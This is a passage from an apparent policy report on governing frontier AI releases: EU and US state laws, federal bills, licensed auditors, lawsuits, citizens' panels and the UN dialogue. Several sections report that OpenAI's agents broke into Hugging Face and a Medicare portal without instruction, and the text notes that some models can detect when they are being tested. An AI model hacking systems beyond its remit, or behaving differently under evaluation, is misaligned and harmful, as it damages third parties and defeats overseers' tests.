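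It also faces pressure from Washington. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months had passed by early December.

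### A voice in the rule, but not in the release

The consultation improved on rules that companies write for themselves. Independent experts drafted the code, outsiders could compare the drafts, and campaigners recovered part of what they had lost on discrimination. The Partnership on AI, which took part but does not develop models, says the final code reflects most of its recommendations. Its members include large AI companies, so its view is weaker evidence that the process worked for campaigners.

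None of the thousand participants gained a say in any particular release. The code encourages developers to find out how their models affect people, but community consultation is one of eight suggested methods, alongside web searches and literature reviews. A developer must state in its framework whether outsiders influence its release decisions, and could comply by writing that they do not. The public sees at most a summary of the developer's reasons, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

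Developers also have stronger rights of appeal than the public. A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. People who think a release is too dangerous can write to the AI Office, but they cannot file a formal complaint against the developer and have no right to a decision. In Cambridge in 1976, by contrast, residents questioned the scientists about a specific laboratory before their council decided whether it could operate.

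People outside the EU gained a little from the code. Applicants to take part in the drafting came from around the world, so a researcher in Nairobi could have commented on the drafts, and foreign public bodies could observe the meetings. Those outside the EU may also benefit if a developer runs the same safety tests for every market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the safety chapter may shape what governments elsewhere expect of developers.

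The code counts a risk as systemic only if it would significantly affect the EU market. A harm confined to Kenya would not qualify, however severe. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic had a similar limit, since officials wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU. Australia has to investigate the Medicare breach under its own law.

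## American laws and bills: disclosure, licensed auditors and power to block

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so the states passed the first binding American rules for frontier models. These rules require developers to disclose how they manage risks but let them decide whether to release each model. Some proposals would introduce government-licensed private auditors or let officials block a model.

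### Disclosure in California and New York

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 before it became law.

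SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties fall on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the part outside evaluators played;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
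- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own published framework, so the company's promises are legally binding. But the developer still writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

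New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
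| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on catastrophic risks | Leaves them to the state's general labour law |

SB 53 lets safety staff take concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act on them, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. These provisions would probably not have helped Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed after he shared a proposal with an outside researcher.

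*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, defends disclosure as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Legislating too early may lock in rules that don't work, but people may get hurt while legislators wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions while the state collects that evidence.

The law may already be missing some of that evidence. Jared Kaplan has said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. If he counted compute the way SB 53 does, the company had no duty to publish reports on those models, although it publishes them anyway. State officials must review the law's definitions every year, and the definition that sets this threshold needs their attention.

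### A law that missed the Hugging Face attack

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures somebody. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

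Disclosure did help outsiders find another possible breach. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. The group could compare OpenAI's commitments with what the company had published, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty. The maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties, while the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3%.

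Attorney General Rob Bonta has used other powers. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that in his November lawsuit for public nuisance and unfair competition, he called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. His office also complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

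California may soon go beyond disclosure. In November Newsom published recommendations that the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing from training onwards, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. The proposals, listed in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), still need legislation. Illinois has already passed a law requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

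SB 53 gives employees a protected way to raise concerns and lets members of the public report incidents to the state. Neither group has a say before a release, and a person harmed by a model cannot sue under SB 53 when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

### Private auditors with a public licence

A government that wants someone to check developers' work needs specialists, whom the companies can usually pay more. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and let them compete. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a system that works roughly like this:

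1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. It requires every developer to buy the services of one of them.
4. The private regulator writes detailed rules for its clients and monitors them.
5. The government audits the private regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fall short.

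Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper or better tests. But because developers choose and pay their regulators, it could also reward leniency, so the system depends on the government's ability to catch lax regulators.

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, made the system voluntary and offered developers an incentive to join. Ball (2025) proposed a similar bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

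| | Regulatory markets | SB 813 as introduced | Ball's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the private body? | The government | The state attorney general | A public authority |
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No |
| What does a developer gain? | Permission to operate | A defence against suits over injury and property damage | Protection from suits over harm that users cause |
| How does the state deal with a lax body? | Audits its results and can revoke its licence | Reviews its reports and can revoke its status | Reviews its licence periodically and can revoke it for negligence |

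Newsom has since signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess models for safety. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Hadfield was one of the experts who advised him on the November recommendations.

Ball wants the private bodies to oversee companies instead of individual models. He argues that a threshold based on today's frontier will eventually cover small firms, and that developers now update their models so often that it is hard to say where one ends and the next begins. Overseeing the whole company would also cover models it uses only internally. He adds that a private body could pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law if they exchanged it directly.

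The protection from lawsuits shifts some of the expected harm onto people outside the bargain. In the first toy example, the release carried an expected harm of 80, of which the developer would have to pay 20. If all the harm came from users' misuse and certification removed the developer's share, other people would bear the whole 80 instead of 60. They would gain only if the auditor's standards cut the expected harm by more than 20. Ball's proposal limits this problem by withholding the protection from developers that behave recklessly or deceptively. The protection also covers only misuse by users, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents acted without a user's instruction.

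These designs would give licensed auditors considerable influence, but much less to the people who might be harmed, unless the state made those people's participation a condition of the licence. Ball focuses on physical harm and property loss, and would add algorithmic bias only if developers were also protected from civil rights suits. A job applicant rejected by a biased model could then lose her current right to sue.

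### Toy example 7: paying the auditor

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models when a market of private regulators makes developers safer. In its evolutionary game theory model, companies and regulators gradually copy the most successful strategies, and some companies behave safely only when their regulator is good at catching unsafe behaviour.

The researchers found that paying auditors for each dangerous practice they catch can backfire. Suppose the government pays 10 per catch, a thorough audit costs 4 and a lax one costs 1. Developers behave well when they expect a thorough audit, so a thorough auditor catches nobody and loses 4. Developers take risks when they expect a lax audit, so a lax auditor that catches them 20% of the time earns 2 − 1 = 1 on average. Auditors therefore learn to be lax, and developers continue their dangerous practices.

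Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors for every audit unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The thorough auditor now earns 10 − 4 = 6. If the government discovers a lax auditor's failure with probability q, that auditor earns 10(1 − q) − 1 = 9 − 10q on average. The thorough auditor therefore earns more when q exceeds 30%.

If the auditor also loses its licence after a failure, and with it future business worth 20, the lax auditor earns only 9 − 30q, and q needs to exceed 10%. Harsh penalties can therefore make up for some weakness in the government's checks, but no penalty works if the government never discovers the failures, so a state that licenses private auditors still needs enough experts to repeat some of their tests.

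### Three bills with power to block

Three bills in Congress would go further by letting the federal government stop a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
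| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What must a developer do before release? | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Obtain approval | Meet government safety standards |
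| Who can block a model? | The government | The government, by refusing approval | The commerce secretary |

The FRONTIER Act is the closest of the three to Hadfield and Clark's idea. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version with Trahan, a Democrat, in July. That version would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal.

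The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not signed on to the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking.

The SAFE AI Act would take the most control from developers. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, have published only a draft. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models grew more capable and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

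These powers would cover internal tests like the ones in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, whereas MONITOR requires approval only before release. A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for refusing. But it excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. Even the SAFE AI Act's evaluators might have missed the attack if they had tested the models only after OpenAI's own experiments.

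Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027. The commerce secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost as soon as it became law.

Democrats take control of Congress in January, and some Republicans may support regulation, but it will probably be hard to pass, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). President Trump dislikes anything that could slow the industry, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

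None of the three bills gives the public a role in individual release decisions, but a proposal from Representative Pramila Jayapal does more to include it. Every AI company would need a public charter, renewed every ten years, and a board that includes a union representative and a public-interest advocate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Those two directors could hear about a dangerous model before its launch, but the rest of the board could outvote them. Jayapal has not yet turned the proposal into a bill.

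### Amodei's outline and compulsory audits

On 30 November Dario Amodei published his own outline for a law. Common Dreams lists its main elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
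- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one.
- Models would have to meet safety thresholds before the company went further.

The 90-day waiting period could slow progress considerably. Suppose a company takes four months to build each model and immediately uses it to help build the next. It produces three generations a year. With the wait, each cycle would take about seven months, so the company would produce fewer than two generations a year. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

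Amodei still opposes a general pause. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which they define as systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities, or that could overpower people. Applying that definition would require deciding when a model had matched human abilities, which people have argued about for years.

Other advocates of regulation want a simpler system of compulsory audits before release. The state would set a safety standard, an independent body would audit each model against it, and a regulator could block any model that failed. Developers would report incidents after release. The rules would at first cover only about ten or twelve companies that each spend at least $10 billion a year on AI research and development.

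The developer would have to write a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is below a set limit. If the evidence was weak, the developer would have to delay the release. By contrast, SB 53 lets a developer publish a worrying assessment and launch the model the same day. The requirement would also remove the fear that a careful company will lose out to a careless one, at least among the companies the law covers.

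Supporters add that a regulator with this power would have the staff and procedures to enforce a pause if one became necessary. But nobody has settled what level of risk should stop a release, and some models can detect when someone is testing them. Qualified auditors are also few, and most depend on contracts with the companies they would audit. Unlike Amodei's outline, the plan would not cover training or internal use.

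### Capture, delay and political misuse

Some critics are suspicious of the companies' support for regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, examined a draft law that Anthropic circulated to legislators in October. He judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are today. Amodei published his tougher outline about six weeks after the draft leaked. He may have changed his position on his own or because of the criticism.

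A Los Angeles Times column, *Of course the government should regulate AI*, compares AI companies to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency tycoon who asked Congress to put his industry under an underfunded regulator. OpenAI wants CAISI to be the main overseer of AI, but the column questions CAISI's independence because nearly every AI company belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent agency.

The companies may also want protection from cheaper rivals. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate from Mozilla that open-weight models are about four months behind the leading closed ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the site that many of the safety concerns are sincere but that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable.

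Private auditors may be open to capture too, since an auditor with only a handful of possible clients has a strong reason not to offend any of them. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. That is a good argument for the SAFE AI Act's approach, provided Congress pays for enough evaluators.

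Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". A paper she co-wrote warns of "regulatory moats" around the largest companies and notes that most industry proposals focus on catastrophes, possibly at the expense of civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

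A more practical objection is delay, because blocking a model to keep it from attackers also keeps it from people who repair software or look for new drugs. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act tries to limit the wait by giving the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the agency missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

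A staff shortage could then allow a dangerous model to be released. A better rule might let the agency ask a judge for more time when it has found specific evidence of danger. The public would also learn little from an NSA review, since much of the evidence would be secret.

A government that can block a model can also use that power to punish a company, so a law would need to require published reasons and a prompt hearing. The June export order against Anthropic's models came with neither. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

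Officials can also misuse this power by never using it. In September Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". A commerce secretary who agreed might approve everything, and the approval could reassure people who would otherwise have been careful. The bills leave stronger state laws in place, which gives some protection because California could still act if the federal government did not.

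### Courts as a route for outsiders

Lina Khan argues that existing liability laws already apply to AI companies. If she is right, people harmed by a model can sue without waiting for Congress to act. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, rejects the defence that OpenAI never intended its agents to break into other systems. She told the AI analyst Gary Marcus that investigators do not drop a case because the suspect says it was an accident. A negligence claimant needs to show only that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.

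That can still be difficult when the company holds the evidence. The SAFE AI Act would help by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. But Ball's proposal would leave people harmed by users' misuse of a model with fewer claims against a certified developer.

Some non-profits are trying to use a lawsuit to prevent harm, although lawsuits normally follow an injury. On 12 November, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and others sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the threat to humanity.

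Those warnings are striking evidence, but the plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Since 2004, private parties who sue under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. Bonta does not have to show this. Fear of future models may not meet the requirement. California judges can also decline to issue an order that would make them supervise a complicated industry, and this one would affect five companies' research programmes.

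Even so, a lawsuit is the only one of these designs that lets outsiders force a developer to answer them. If the companies fail to get the case dismissed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Testimony in Musk's lawsuit against Altman revealed OpenAI's two delayed models.

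## Public panels and the United Nations process

A lawsuit lets outsiders object to a decision a developer has already made. Since 2023, some developers have asked members of the public for their views in advance, and in 2026 the United Nations opened a forum where every country can discuss AI governance. These efforts reach far more people than a company board or a standards body, but none has given those people a say in whether a developer releases a model.

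### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of written principles. In the original method, the model compares possible answers during training and learns to favour the one that fits a principle better. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried replacing its list with one from the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

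1. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region.
2. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, using an online platform called Polis. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.
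4. They ranked these by how widely different groups agreed with them, and kept the top ones until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

To rank the statements in step 4, the software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, then multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other. If one group is twice as large as the other, a statement backed by everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller one has 90% support overall but scores only 1 × 0.7 = 0.70. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would be included, even though the first has more support overall.

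*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority large enough to form its own voting group, but not a smaller one. If 5% of the people in each of two groups reject a statement and everyone else accepts it, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and gets in, even if that 5% are the only people it would hurt.

The public's constitution shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and did equally well in mathematics and language understanding. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the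 other model refused to answer.

These results show that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed the public's principles. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this research to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, according to their model card, but it did not let the public decide the rest of the document.

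Participants had no chance to discuss releases. The researchers told them they were writing rules for a chatbot's behaviour, and removed suggestions that a constitution could not put into effect, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. They would presumably also have removed a demand for longer safety tests before launch.

### What companies have asked since

OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025 but asked people to rank sample answers rather than write rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. OpenAI then used a model to rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and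 criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the rankings suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible. It did not check with the participants that it had understood them. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in its hierarchy of instructions, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all the others.

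The first Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, reports a later, much larger survey about AI policy. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. In Anthropic's paraphrase of the question, 71% said the government should be involved in "the development and regulation of AI". Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government, 20% for international bodies and 43% for independent experts.

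The 71% figure doesn't show how much government involvement people want, because "involved" could mean anything from publishing advice to banning a model. When the survey asked about eight specific areas, a majority wanted more than a minimal government role in only two, privacy and child safety. When asked to choose the three best ways to make AI serve humanity, 47% of respondents included holding companies legally liable for harm, 29% independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% slowing development for safety. Anthropic has called for regulation, so it has an interest in finding that the public wants it, but it also published the finding that few people trust companies like itself.

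| | Collective Constitutional AI | Collective alignment | Anthropic Public Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,002 American adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | 51,993 Americans |
| What they did | Wrote and voted on principles | Ranked sample answers | Answered a survey |
| Subject | A chatbot's behaviour | A chatbot's behaviour | Hopes, fears and policy |
| Who decided what to do with the results | The researchers, for an experimental model | OpenAI | Anthropic |
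| Reported question on whether to release a particular model | None | None | None |

In July 2026 Anthropic invited people to send it difficult questions about AI. The first example in *Inviting hard questions* (2026) is "Who decides the rules for AI?" The company promised to report publicly what it was doing about the questions and where it might fall short. Critics can check these reports, but the promise does not oblige Anthropic to change a decision.

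### Approval without power

Consulting people can make a decision look legitimate even if they had no influence on it. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of this in 2020 and called it "participation-washing". Cohen and Suzor also cite interviews with AI practitioners by Groves and colleagues, who found that commercial laboratories tended to use "narrowly scoped, rapid input consultations". The laboratories asked for opinions on a product they had already planned, and seldom asked what problem it should solve or whether to build it.

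The companies' exercises partly fit this description. Both companies chose the subject, and OpenAI also chose the prompts and reviewed the results internally. But it would be unfair to call the exercises pure publicity, because the companies published their methods, their data or both, and acknowledged weaknesses. OpenAI, for example, said that a process with so many automated parts might not confer enough legitimacy.

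It also makes sense to consult the public first on how a chatbot should answer, because people can judge whether an answer is rude or biased by reading it. To judge whether a model should be released, they would need evidence about hacking or biological weapons that a short online survey cannot convey. A panel that meets for several weekends could take in much more of that evidence.

### Panels chosen by lot

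A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who study a question before they vote on it. Ireland's assembly of 2016–18 had 99 members and a judge as its chair. A polling company recruited the members to match the population by age, sex, region and social class. They spent five weekends on abortion, hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, and recommended liberalising the law. The government had promised to respond to each recommendation. In 2018 it held a referendum, in which two thirds of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban.

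France's climate assembly of 150 citizens had less success. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", then rejected three and diluted others, and the assembly had no way to make him keep his promise.

Since 2019, a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot has picked the subjects for citizens' assemblies in Belgium's small German-speaking community. The community's parliament makes the final decision on the assemblies' recommendations, but it must give reasons if it rejects them, which makes them harder to ignore.

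Meta has piloted citizens' assemblies too, as Cohen and Suzor mention. Choosing members by lottery makes it harder for a company to fill a panel with its supporters, but the company can still choose the question and ignore the answer. For a panel on AI to be independent, someone other than the developer would have to pay for it, choose the witnesses and publish the report. Neither the European code nor the American bills in Congress would set up such a panel.

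### Toy example 8: a hundred people set a limit

Suppose a regulator invites 10,000 randomly chosen people to join a panel on AI. Of the 2,000 who are enthusiasts, 10% accept, but only 2.5% of the other 8,000 do. That gives 200 volunteers from each group, so half the volunteers are enthusiasts, compared with a fifth of the population. A second lottery corrects this by drawing 20 enthusiasts and 80 others. This works only because the regulator asked people about their attitude to AI. If it had balanced the panel only by age and sex, it might have ended up with far too many enthusiasts.

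The hundred members meet for four weekends. They question developers, independent testers, a hospital that wants better models and a water company that fears cyberattacks. The regulator then asks them for the highest yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack they would accept from a new model in return for its benefits. They settle on 1 in 1,000.

Months later, testers put the risk from one developer's next model at 3 in 1,000. If the panel's limit is only advice, the regulator can let the developer go ahead anyway. If the law makes the regulator apply the limit or defend an exception in court, the developer has to add safeguards or wait, and the panel's members have influenced a release without seeing the model.

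### Speed, expertise and secrecy

The most obvious objection to such a panel is that it would be too slow. The citizens' board in Cambridge took about five months to judge one type of laboratory, while the American government's extra checks delayed GPT-5.6 by only 13 days. The panel could avoid this problem for familiar dangers by setting a limit in advance. If a model presented a danger the panel had never considered, officials would have to act first and consult it later.

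Lack of expertise is harder to overcome. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had gone badly, although they recommended more education for communities with little experience of it. The lay members of the Cambridge board overcame it, but the panel in the example still relied on testers to produce the figure of 3 in 1,000. Real tests for biological weapons have given ambiguous results, and whoever turns such results into a number has much of the power. The panel should therefore also decide what to do when testers disagree, for instance by requiring the developer to use the higher estimate.

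A public panel can set general limits on AI without seeing all the secret details. To set a limit on cyberattacks, for example, members need to know that a model can find serious flaws in banking software, but not where the flaws are. American courts already give jurors summaries in place of some classified documents. To review a particular model, a panel would need more detail, and a few members might need security clearance.

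A national panel would still leave out foreigners. If Americans chosen by lot had decided who could use Mythos in June 2026, they might have been as willing as the Commerce Department to cut off a hospital in Britain.

### The countries with no seat

Most countries have no frontier developer, and many have had no part in the main international discussions either. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group appointed by the Secretary-General, counted the parties to seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the G7 ministers' statement and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits. It found that 118 countries had joined none of them and only seven had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

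| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Africa | 48 of 54 |

The count excludes regional agreements and does not treat membership of the European Union or the African Union as involvement in itself, so it somewhat overstates the isolation of African states. It also measures influence over shared principles, not over releases. Britain and Canada had joined all seven initiatives, but the American export order in June 2026 cut off their citizens along with everyone else's.

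Even a country with a seat may struggle to use it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Other governments therefore depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt to local needs.

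### Forty scientists

The UN General Assembly created that panel in August 2025 to give every government the same independent evidence. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets its size at 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also helped write the European code, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

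The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United States called the panel and the related intergovernmental dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called for a vote and asked for rules that would guarantee those countries a fair part in AI governance.

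The panel's limited powers make the objection about overreach hard to support. It reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It cannot consider military AI. The resolution gives it no right to test a model or demand a developer's records, and UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* states that the panel will not set rules or enforce standards. The co-chairs also declined to recommend any policies, because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

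Governments also disagreed about how closely they should be involved with the panel. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted more influence over nominations and some role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. A government that cannot afford its own AI institute may see nominations as its only way to have a say, but scientists who answer to governments are less free to criticise them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the first report did not explain how the panel secures its independence.

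The panel published that report on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each full assessment. A cycle that long would be useless for frontier models, though it allows much more review.

### Two days in Geneva

The scientists presented their findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* also reports more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society and academia. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

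Six months of consultation preceded the Geneva dialogue and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that over half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society submitted more than any other group. Governments gave top priority to building countries' capacity to use and govern AI, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Governments in Geneva may therefore not share the priorities of the citizens they represent.

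The result was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits, so countries need investment and cooperation.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, especially the protection of children.
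- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring everyone together.

Few, if any, governments would object to any of these, and none of them commits a developer to anything. Governments may also agree less about human rights than they appear to. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that neither the statement by the developing countries' group and China nor Japan's statement mentioned human rights, whereas the European Union and Australia wanted AI grounded in human rights law. It identifies universal access to AI as the subject most likely to produce real commitments.

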